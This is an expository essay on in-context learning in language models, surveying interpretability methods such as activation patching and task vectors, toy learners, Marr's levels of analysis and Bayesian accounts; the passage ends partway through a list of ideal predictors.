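# What would count as an adequate explanation of in-context learning

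## In-context learning and the claim that it is a black box

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to improve at a task using information in its prompt, while its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay unchanged. For example, a prompt might have a dozen lines, each with a short sentence, an arrow and one of two meaningless labels, "foo" or "bar". Sentences about pleasant evenings are labelled "foo", and sentences about cold soup and rude waiters are labelled "bar". The last line is a complaint with its label missing, and the model continues with "bar". Nothing in the training text ties "bar" to bad meals, so the model must have got the connection from the prompt. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) study prompts of this kind in three models with three to four billion parameters each.

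Each worked example in such a prompt is a demonstration, and the unanswered line at the end is the query. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, put the idea formally. A task is a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and answers. Some pairs drawn from it form the demonstrations D, and a model F with fixed weights θ then produces an answer to the query Q:

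Â = F_θ(D, Q)

The model's performance is the average score of Â against the correct answer A over many draws of D and Q. This definition covers only learning from worked examples, which is the case that most explanations address. Brown and colleagues, who introduced the term "in-context learning" in 2020, also counted learning from plain instructions, and later writers add reasoning traces and feedback. Some explanations describe the learner, meaning the rule that turns any set of demonstrations into a way of answering, while others describe only the learned function that results from one set.

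### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model's answer is "bar" when "bar" gets a higher probability than "foo" after the final arrow.

Inside, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which the network's layers revise one after another. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the revision, with some technical details left out, as

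h_i^l = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^l + f_i^l

Here h_i^l is the vector of token i after layer l, a_i^l is what the layer's attention heads add, and f_i^l is what its MLP adds. The running vector h is the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so a later component can read what an earlier one wrote. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore compares the stream to a shared memory.

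Attention heads move information between tokens. A head working at one token assigns weights that sum to 1 to that token and the earlier ones, reads from their residual streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at its own token. An MLP (a small feed-forward network) works on one token at a time, so all information about the demonstrations reaches the final arrow through attention heads. Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the models that Gao and Gao study, has 1,152 heads, with 32 in each of its 36 layers.

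*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes in its definition of in-context learning that the weights θ stay frozen and only the hidden states, the vectors inside the network, change as the model processes the prompt. Whatever the model has learned about "foo" and "bar" from the demonstrations is stored in those vectors, and is lost when a new prompt omits the demonstrations.

### Ablation and activation patching

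Anyone with a copy of the model can print every weight and every vector. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes a trained network as fully transparent in a mathematical sense. But the printout does not show which numbers produce the answer, or how. To find out, researchers change something inside the network and observe the output.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or replacing it with the component's average output over many prompts. If the model stops favouring the right label after researchers ablate a head, the answer depended on something the head did. But ablation is imprecise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's vectors carry the fact that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum,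 and that the sentence states a location, and ablating a component can disturb any of these.

Activation patching is more selective. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one component's value with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark, since only the landmark differs between the prompts. The same method works on the labelling prompt. The researcher replaces one complaint with a compliment, leaves the other tokens unchanged, and copies values across one head at a time.

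Copying a component's activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying them from the corrupted run into the normal one tests whether it is necessary. If the answer needs both head A and head B, restoring either alone achieves nothing, and corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either head is enough, corrupting one has no effect, and an experimenter who tries only that will wrongly conclude that neither plays a part. In real networks, some heads have little effect until researchers disable another head, and then they compensate for much of the loss. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70 per cent of it.

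Results of this kind hold for the prompts in the experiment, and Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that they give no information about other prompts. The results also depend on how the experimenter intervened. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), which treats patching as a type of ablation, lists six choices in any such test, including the size of the pieces, the replacement value and the token positions, and notes that past work combined them in many different ways. A claim that a set of heads accounts for 80 per cent of a behaviour means little unless the reader knows those choices.

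### The challenge of 2024

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) listed 18 open problems in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, the first titled "In-Context Learning (ICL) Is Black-Box". They said that nobody had a robust account of why in-context learning emerges in large-scale training or how it works. They described two competing theories and found both incomplete.

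One theory is that in-context learning is sophisticated pattern matching. During training, the model learns heuristics tied to its training text, and the prompt determines which of them apply. In one version, the model infers a hidden topic from the demonstrations and continues the text accordingly. In another, the model retrieves a learned template that fits the prompt and inserts the prompt's words into it.

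According to the other theory, learned optimisation or mesa-optimisation, training produces weights that run their own learning algorithm, with its own objective, on the data in the prompt. Much of the support comes from mathematical constructions. One proof that Anwar and colleagues cite shows that a transformer with 2L layers can simulate L steps of gradient descent, the standard method of reducing error by small adjustments, on a two-layer neural network. The proof establishes that such weights are possible, but Anwar and colleagues regarded it as unsettled whether training on ordinary text finds them.

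Behavioural experiments had given mixed evidence on whether models learn from demonstrations or only match patterns. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that replacing the labels in the demonstrations with random ones barely hurt performance on a range of tasks. This fits pattern matching, since the demonstrations then seem mainly to help the model identify a familiar task. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa, but still scored answers against the true labels. On a two-way choice, a model that followed the demonstrations should score below 50 per cent, while one that ignored them should keep its original score. Small models' scores barely changed. The accuracy of one large OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent,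 so it was mostly following the flipped labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt and that models can learn truly novel tasks in context, but that they struggle to fully overcome preferences acquired in training.

These results rule out the crudest form of pattern matching, in which the labels have no effect on the model's output, but they do not establish learned optimisation. A model could learn during training a general routine for looking up which label went with which kind of sentence, and that routine would handle "foo" and "bar" without optimising anything. Gao and Gao describe a mechanism much like this in their models.

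Anwar and colleagues also listed what the pattern-matching theories leave out:

- learning from interactive feedback, where the model tries something and the prompt then records how it went
- learning several tasks within one prompt
- learning tasks in sequence
- learning novel tasks, such as reasoning about examples unlike those in training

Some of the theories also assume that text comes from a simpler process than the one that produces natural language. The evidence for learned optimisation was similarly limited, since it came mostly from simple supervised problems such as fitting a line to points. Even an excellent explanation of the labelling prompt would leave most of this list unexplained.

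Anwar and colleagues worried that in-context learning would make models hard to predict. Developers test a model before users write their prompts, so if a prompt can teach the model something new, those tests do not establish what it will do later. The researchers feared that a deployed model might gain dangerous capabilities this way or bypass its safeguards. They cited a proof that a fairly small transformer can approximate any continuous function when given a suitable prompt. If the same is true of real models, it might be impossible to block every harmful prompt. But the proof requires hand-built weights and unrealistically long prompts, so in 2024 it was unclear how much the result mattered in practice.

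*Beyond the Black Box*, a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (January 2026), still calls the mechanism of in-context learning an open question. It presents the two theories as an "algorithmic camp" and a "representation camp".

### What "black box" can mean

Calling in-context learning a "black box" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that nobody has explained it yet. A stronger one is that present methods cannot explain it, however long people use them. The strongest is that no method ever could. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) makes a similar distinction for AI in general. Under "standard" opacity, the analysts do not know what the system does, and under "deep" opacity, they cannot possibly know, even after their best efforts.

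Anwar and colleagues made the two weaker claims. They wrote that the interpretability techniques of the time were not scalable or general enough to explain in-context learning as a whole, and they recommended case studies of particular tasks instead. They also posed eight research questions about in-context learning, which suggests they thought it could be explained.

Whether in-context learning must remain a black box depends on whether the obstacles to explaining it are fundamental limits or tooling limits. A fundamental limit would remain however much interpretability methods improved, while a tooling limit could be removed by better methods or more work with existing ones. Some older uses of "impossible" describe tooling limits. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's notion of essential opacity, which applies when an agent cannot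 come to know how a system works. Zednik points out that "cannot" here is relative to the agent's time, money and computing power, so better techniques reduce what is impossible to know.

Opinion is divided on whether neural networks are opaque in principle or only in practice. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both senses, partly because the systems form their own models of the data. This seems too quick. Nobody knows the algorithm at the outset because no engineer wrote it, but it does not follow that nobody can find it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. They grant that explanations of a network's internals are often incomplete, scale poorly to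 large models and do not guarantee control, but call these "open challenges but not fundamental barriers" because active research is addressing them. That is a reason for hope, but it does not show that the research will succeed.

Neither position can be assessed without saying what an explanation has to achieve. On Humphreys's analysis, which Zednik adopts, a system is opaque to someone who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and which elements are relevant depends on what the person wants to explain. Four standards are in play for in-context learning:

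- **Marr's three levels.** An explanation should state what problem the model solves and why, which algorithm solves it, and how the network carries the algorithm out, following the vision scientist David Marr.
- **Causal completeness.** The components that an explanation names should produce the behaviour when researchers ablate everything else, and the behaviour should fail without them.
- **Prediction.** An explanation should forecast what the model does on prompts that played no part in building it.
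- **Compression.** The explanation, together with a record of whatever it leaves unexplained, should take fewer bits to write down than the network does.

A single piece of work can meet some of these standards and not others. Gao and Gao state a clear algorithm for the labelling task, a lookup that matches the query against stored demonstrations, and say which heads perform each step. This largely meets Marr's standard. The result on causal completeness is mixed. When the labels were ordinary words, the named heads in two of the three models kept 81 and 86 per cent of the part of the model's preference that follows the demonstrations. Their formula for how heads divide their attention, fitted on prompts with twelve demonstrations, predicted correctly on a new set with one demonstration per class but failed on longer prompts. As for compression, the final list for Qwen3-4B-Base includes 189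 of the 1,152 heads, and it takes as given much of the early processing that identifies the kind of sentence.

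## Explaining a learner and explaining a learned function

An explanation of the labelling prompt can account for three different things. The first is a single answer, the "bar" after the last complaint. The second is how the model would label any other sentence after the same demonstrations. The third is what the model would do with different demonstrations, such as ones that swap "foo" and "bar" or sort sentences by length instead of mood.

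A learner is a map A that takes any set of demonstrations D and returns a learned function f_D = A(D), which takes a query and returns an answer. For a language model, f_D(Q) = F_θ(D, Q), so f_D is the model with its demonstrations held fixed at D. Every model has a learner in this sense, because fixing the first input of a two-input function always leaves a function of the second. Whether the network works in two stages, condensing D before processing Q, is an empirical question.

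### Two learners that agree on one prompt

Suppose the task is to multiply by an unknown number. Each demonstration is a pair (x, y), and the learner chooses a slope w for the line y = wx. A least-squares learner chooses the slope with the smallest sum of squared errors, which is ŵ = Σxy / Σx². A two-slope learner has memorised the slopes 1 and 4 and picks whichever fits the demonstrations better.

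On the demonstrations (1, 1) and (2, 2), least squares gives ŵ = (1 + 4)/(1 + 4) = 1, so it predicts 3 at x = 3. Slope 1 fits perfectly, so the two-slope learner also predicts 3. On (1, 2) and (2, 4), least squares gives ŵ = (2 + 8)/5 = 2 and predicts 6. The two-slope learner still predicts 3, because the squared error is 1 + 4 = 5 for slope 1 and 4 + 16 = 20 for slope 4.

The two-slope learner behaves like least squares followed by rounding to 1 or 4, with the switch at 2.5. The squared error of any slope s equals the squared error of ŵ plus (s − ŵ)²Σx², so the learner always picks the memorised slope nearer to ŵ.

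| Demonstrations | ŵ | Least-squares answer at x = 3 | Two-slope answer at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (2, 2) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| (1, 3), (2, 6) | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| (1, 1), (2, 8) | 3.4 | 10.2 | 12 |

On the first prompt, both learners return the function f(x) = x, so even a full explanation of that function doesn't show how the learners differ. Explaining the single answer is even less informative, because 3 at x = 3 also fits the constant function f(x) = 3. Tracing the arithmetic inside each learner would help, since it might reveal that one of them makes a comparison with slope 4. But such a trace is already a partial explanation of the learner, and it covers only the steps that this prompt triggers.

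### What an account of a learner must supply

An account of a learner has to include its prior, or inductive bias, meaning what it favours before it has any demonstrations. One line of theory treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference over tasks. In the version that Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, set out, every task t has a prior probability π(t), which comes from training, and each demonstration reweights it:

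p(t | D) ∝ π(t) × p(x₁, y₁ | t) × … × p(x_N, y_N | t)

Both toy learners fit this formula if the noise in y follows a bell curve. The least-squares learner starts with equal weight on all slopes, while the two-slope learner starts with its weight split equally between slopes 1 and 4.

The account should also give the learning curve, or how performance changes as demonstrations accumulate. Suppose the true slope is 1, every demonstration has x = 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The least-squares slope is then typically off by 1 after one demonstration, by 0.5 after four and by 0.1 after a hundred. The two-slope learner errs only when ŵ exceeds 2.5, which happens about one time in 15 after one demonstration and one time in 740 after four. It learns much faster here because its prior happens to contain the right slope.

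If the true slope is 2, extra demonstrations only make the two-slope learner more certain to pick 1. An account of a learner should therefore also include what it cannot learn. The least-squares learner has limits too. It cannot learn y = x + 1, for example, because that line does not pass through the origin. Tong and colleagues point out that in the Bayesian account no evidence can select a task whose prior probability is zero, but that a model may still carry out such a task by chaining familiar ones. A system that could apply the two-slope learner's functions in sequence could multiply by 16, for instance, but not by 2. They take the plan for the chain as given, and their error bound adds up the errors of the steps, so one bad step can spoil the result.

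Finally, the account should cover how the learner handles conflicting evidence. The demonstrations (1, 1) and (2, 8) imply slopes of 1 and 4, respectively. The least-squares learner fits a slope of 3.4, which matches neither, while the two-slope learner follows the second demonstration. The same question arises for a language model when the labels in a prompt contradict what the words normally mean.

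### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether language models really do work in two stages. They proposed that the first L layers compress the demonstrations into one vector, the task vector, and that the remaining layers apply it to the query. A normal run cannot test this, because the early layers can read the query and the later ones can still read the demonstrations. The researchers therefore split the work between two runs:

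1. They gave the model demonstrations such as "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and copied the residual-stream vector at the last arrow after layer L.
2. They gave the model only the real query, "Corn →", and overwrote the arrow's vector at layer L with the copy.

The real query appears only in the second run, which contains no demonstrations, so any information the model has about the task in that run came through the vector. The researchers found the best L by trial, and it was an intermediate layer in every model.

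Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without demonstrations or a vector, the models reached only 10 to 20 per cent accuracy. Results varied widely by task and model. LLaMA 13B named the next letter of the alphabet with 100 per cent accuracy using the vector and 94 per cent using real demonstrations, while Pythia 2.8B translated English words into French with 28 per cent accuracy using the vector and 60 per cent using demonstrations. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector has successfully formed only if its performance comes close to that of ordinary in-context learning and beats that of the model without demonstrations. The French translation result does not meet the first condition.

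Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. When the prompt demonstrated the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the model followed the vector's task in 77 and 78 per cent of cases. The later layers thus rely mostly on the vector even when they have access to the demonstrations.

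Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from individual attention heads. For each task, they averaged every head's output at the final token over many prompts. They then ran prompts with shuffled labels, which no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. They measured each head's effect by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they took the ten with the largest effect across all tasks and summed those heads' averages for each task to get that task's function vector. They then added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network.

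On six tasks, including finding opposites and forming plurals, the function vector raised GPT-J's average score from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent without demonstrations and from 39.1 to 90.8 per cent with shuffled demonstrations. Llama 2 70B, for which the researchers used 100 heads, went from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent without demonstrations. These scores count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper demonstrations, so they measure how much of that ability the vector reproduces. The vector also works in ordinary prose. When GPT-J continued the sentence 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', the vector for opposites raised the share of continuations that gave the opposite of x from 0.3 to 67.7 per cent.

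### What the vectors leave open

In the toy example, a task vector corresponds to the stored slope. After (1, 1) and (2, 2), a researcher could copy the number 1 out of either learner, insert it into a fresh run and recover y = x. The experiment would succeed for both learners but would not show what either does with (1, 2) and (2, 4). A function vector is even less tied to any particular prompt, because averaging over many prompts removes the differences between sets of demonstrations.

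The vector only partly explains even the learned function. Todd and colleagues write that the vector triggers a procedure rather than performing the task itself. A vector that triggers translation into French need not contain any French words, because the later layers have to supply them. A full account would also predict what happens when researchers combine vectors, which has had uneven results. By adding and subtracting the vectors for simpler tasks, Todd and colleagues made one for "name the capital of the last country in the list". It reached 60 per cent accuracy in GPT-J, compared with 32 per cent for ten ordinary demonstrations. The same method for "translate the last word into French" reached 6 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they explain neither how the transformer forms the task vector nor how it uses it.

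The best reply is that finding the learner's output is a large step towards explaining the learner. If one vector encodes the task, the learner for these tasks is unlikely to be one that has to return to the demonstrations for every query, as a nearest-neighbour method does. Researchers can also study A directly by changing the demonstrations and measuring how the vector changes. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task from different demonstrations and found that those for the same task lay close together. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations, which would be a simple formula for part of A.

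Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, went further and proposed a prior. In their theory, related tasks differ along only a few directions, and the learner only has to estimate a task's position along them. They proved results for a type of linear regression and tested the idea in Llama-3-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. Patching a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions from a good prompt into a corrupted one restored 78.8 per cent of the lost accuracy, while patching all the other dimensions restored none. The result fits a learner with a narrow prior, but the experiment locates the task information without showing how the network estimates it.

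The reply is persuasive as a research strategy, but it leaves the gap open. None of these results gives a learning curve or a list of tasks that the model cannot learn. The vectors also fail on tasks much like the toy example. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that function vectors did not carry the task in existing small transformers trained to fit numerical functions. Their alternative method gives every head a weight set by gradient descent, and it does work on regression. But because the method tunes the weights to produce correct answers, its success shows that a useful combination of heads exists, and is weaker evidence that the model uses it. For the labelling prompt, the lookup that Gao and Gao describe compares the query with stored demonstrations, so there may be no single vector to find.

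### Recognising a task or learning one

The two-slope learner only recognises tasks it already knows, while the least-squares learner can learn new ones. Researchers have run experiments with altered labels to test whether language models are more like the first learner or the second.

The random-label result favours recognition. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered the performance of 12 models by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Other changes reduced performance more. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Performance hardly improved beyond eight demonstrations. Wrong labels did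 matter in some cases. For example, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the contrast into a definition. A model is only recognising a task if its answer depends on the demonstration inputs and the demonstration labels as two separate collections, so that it makes no difference which label goes with which input:

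p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Task learning, by contrast, uses the pairing of inputs with labels. The researchers compared correct, random and abstract labels on 16 datasets. A model given random labels can only recognize the task, while a model given abstract labels, such as numbers assigned afresh in every prompt, has to learn it. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples, but scores stayed flat with larger models and more examples. Scores with abstract labels started low and rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones.

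Flipped labels are a harder test because the demonstrations then contradict the model's prior. In tests by Wei and colleagues, even text-davinci-002 followed the flipped labels mostly but not completely. Its accuracy was 22.5 per cent, whereas reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell no lower than chance, so the flipped labels at most cancelled their prior and did not reverse it. Kossen and colleagues found that LLaMA and Falcon models also usually did significantly worse with flipped labels.

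Further training can change the balance. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, extra training on tasks phrased as instructions. When every label was flipped, the original models' accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent, while the tuned versions never dropped below chance. Yet with "foo" and "bar" as labels, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the original by 9.6 percentage points. Tuning had strengthened the prior attached to familiar labels and improved learning from unfamiliar ones. A single score for "how much the model learns" would not show both changes, which is a reason to describe the prior and the learning curve separately.

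The contrast between recognition and learning is less sharp than these experiments suggest. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern in the demonstrations back to something from training. The distinction also blurs under the Bayesian formula, where even the least-squares learner "recognises" one slope among infinitely many. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that if training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can learn those tasks efficiently from a prompt. They concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying tasks than learning them, but this depends largely on the assumption that the tasks are already in the mixture. It is more informative to ask how broad the prior is and how much evidence it takes to overcome it.

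The distinction between task recognition and task learning may still correspond to a difference within the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies different attention heads for each. The top recognition heads attend more to the demonstration labels, and the top learning heads attend more to the query. Both sets of heads are parts of one learner, so an account of the learner would have to explain how their outputs combine when they conflict.

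### Evidence from artificial tasks

Ordinary language tasks make it hard to measure how well a model learns in context, because nobody knows exactly what the model saw in training. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) used nine formal tasks with as little natural language in the data as possible, such as checking whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros or whether a path solves a maze. Four models made 1.89 million predictions each, with up to 100 demonstrations per prompt. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5 per cent of the entries, so a model that had learned a task could score at most 95 per cent.

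Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations, whereas performance in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* levelled off after eight. The difference makes sense if a model only has to identify a familiar task but needs data to learn an unfamiliar one. Part of the early improvement came from formatting, because answers in the wrong format counted as errors and extra demonstrations help with format. The best average was 94 per cent for spotting a fixed pattern in a string and 63 per cent for the maze, although a simple machine with a fixed, finite memory can do either. On a task that required adding up a vending machine's balance, the models stayed near 16 per cent however many demonstrations they had.

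De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning but not a robust one, because accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the demonstrations, most steeply for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. This verdict depends on a demanding definition, which requires low error on inputs from any distribution, whereas the usual theory of learnability draws the test inputs from the same distribution as the examples. De Wynter also notes that conventional methods such as decision trees beat the models' average on half the tasks, but those methods had 2,000 training examples. The study used models from 2023 and 2024 and left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but still be brittle. The learning curves and the failure on addition are therefore more useful than the overall verdict. They show what particular learners can and cannot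 do, which few studies of task vectors try to show.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a test for real language models that is close to the two-slope example. Each prompt uses invented word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows three of the four combinations on made-up words, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model must then write the word for many big wugs. A model that applies the definitions writes "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the ending of the closest example writes "wug-or-um". The two methods give the same answer on most prompts but different answers on this one. Because the words and endings are new every time, the model cannot recall either answer from training. Both methods use the pairings in the prompt, so both count as task learning in Pan and colleagues' sense, but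 they generalise differently.

Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the one that follows the definitions, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. Yang and colleagues then blocked attention from the answer position to individual parts of the prompt. Blocking the ending of the closest example changed the preference most in models that copied, while blocking the requested word ("many") changed it most in models that applied the definitions.

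A model can also switch from one method to the other during training. In early versions of OLMo-2-7B, the closest example controlled the answer. Control shifted to the requested word between 336 and 630 billion training tokens. But accuracy on a four-way choice rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to write the missing form unaided at about 3.6 trillion. An explanation of the learner in an early version would therefore be wrong about the finished model, even on prompts where both give the same answer.

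## Explanation at three levels: the problem, the algorithm and the network

In *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that a complete understanding of an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

The computational level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds prices, and it adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill:

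- Buying nothing costs nothing.
- The order of the goods does not affect the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not affect it either.
- Returning an item for a refund cancels its price.

Marr argued that these rules define addition, which makes it the right operation for the job. (They leave a little room, since a register that went back to zero after 999.99 would also obey them.)

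The algorithmic level covers how the device does this, including a representation, such as decimal digits, and a procedure, such as adding the rightmost column first and carrying. A binary register would store 37 as 100101 and carry at 2 instead of 10, but its totals would be the same. The implementation level covers the physical parts. A child using a pencil may follow the same procedure as a register using wires and transistors.

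Marr thought no level could replace the others, because they constrain each other only loosely. A machine can add using different systems of digits, and a machine that uses any one system can be built from different materials. Marr's main opponents were scientists who hoped to explain vision from nerve cells upwards. "You cannot understand stereopsis simply by thinking about neurons," Marr wrote of the ability to see depth with two eyes. Understanding stereopsis also requires a theory of why two flat images contain enough information to recover depth. But that theory cannot identify the brain's algorithm. Marr and Tomaso Poggio kept their theory of stereopsis but replaced their first algorithm, because experiments on human perception showed that the brain did not use it.

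Marr thought some phenomena could be explained without all three levels. Afterimages mainly need a physical explanation. Explaining why a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two shapes also requires an account of those shapes. Marr also accepted that linking the levels in full detail might be impractical. Physicists, for example, describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, and need only show that this description is consistent with the motion of the particles.

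### The levels applied to language models

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) begins at the computational level because the designers chose the training objective and so know it for certain. The objective is to predict the next token, so a system shaped by it should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this ought not to matter. In one experiment the paper describes, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97 per cent accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

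For the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues borrow methods that cognitive psychologists use to infer mental processes from patterns of error and judgements of similarity. For example, language models rate musical notes an octave apart as especially alike, which suggests a spiral-shaped representation of pitch. For the implementation level, they draw on interpretability methods, including activation patching.

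Next-token prediction is the objective behind everything a language model does, so citing it does not explain in-context learning in particular. A computational account also has to show why predicting text would lead a model to learn from its prompt.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave such an account. Documents have themes that persist from sentence to sentence, and a model that works out the theme predicts the rest better. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On this account, the model treats the prompt as a document and infers its hidden theme, or concept:

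p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts and becomes an integral when the concepts vary continuously. As demonstrations accumulate, the second factor concentrates on the concept they share.

Prompts look unlike training text, which makes the right concept harder to infer. For example, a prompt may go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography would not do. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's answers still become the best possible as demonstrations accumulate, provided that each one does more to distinguish the right concept from others than the unnatural transitions between demonstrations do to obscure it. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly, that the concept is among those in training, and that each concept produces text through a hidden Markov model, a process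 that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each.

The researchers tested the theory on artificial text built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, but it stayed flat when the training text contained only one concept. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five new concepts.

The theory assumes that a network fits the training text perfectly, so it cannot explain why networks with nearly the same fit differ so much in their accuracy in context. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out text, 1.33, but reached 81 and 85 per cent accuracy respectively. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but reached 96 per cent.

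Researchers also disagree about whether large language models are Bayesian at all. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year arguing that the models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian inference requires when the order of the data doesn't matter. The property means roughly that a learner's forecasts should not drift on average when it treats its own forecasts as new data.

Even if language models are not Bayesian, ideal predictors with two different priors over tasks are useful for comparison. A memorizing predictor assumes that the task is one of the K tasks seen in training, t₁ to t_K, each equally likely beforehand. For a query x and demonstrations D, it gives the answer y the probability

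M(y | x, D) = Σ_k w_k × p(y | x, t_k), where w_k = p(D | t_k) / Σ_j p(D | t_j)

The weight w_k is the probability that the task is t_k, given the demonstrations. A generalizing predictor assumes instead that the task comes from the whole family from which the training tasks were drawn, with a prior π(t):

G(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) × p(t | D) dt, where p(t | D) is π(t) after the demonstrations have reweighted it

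In the multiplication example, the two-slope learner behaves like a memorizing predictor that picks the likelier slope, while least squares gives the average prediction of a generalizing predictor.

### Four predictors and four phases

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives the most complete three-level account of in-context learning so far, though for a very small network. The researchers generated their own data, so they could write out the formulas for both kinds of predictor.

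The data come from Markov chains over ten states. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one, so a ten-by-ten table describes the whole chain. The researchers drew K tables at random before training and kept them fixed, so K is the task diversity. Each training sequence had up to 256 states and came from one of these chains, with nothing to indicate which. The network had to predict every next state. Each pair of neighbouring states works like a demonstration, since it shows what followed a given state, and the current state is the query.

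The network is a transformer with two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, and a residual stream of 64 numbers. Gibson and colleagues compared its output with four ideal predictors. One-point predictors learn about the chain only from how often each state has occurred, while two-point predictors use how often each state has followed each other state.

Take the sequence 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 5, 3, 2, 8, 3, and consider the probability that 7 comes next:

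- **One-point generalizing.** The state 7 makes up two of the ten states so far. The formula is (count + 1) / (length + 10), which gives 3/20, or 0.15.
- **Two-point generalizing.** The state 3 has had three successors, and two of them were 7. The formula is (times 7 followed 3, plus 1) / (times anything followed 3, plus 10), which gives 3/13, or 0.23.
- **One-point memorizing.** The predictor weights each training chain by how well it accounts for the frequencies of the states. It then averages the chains' probabilities for moving from 3 to 7.
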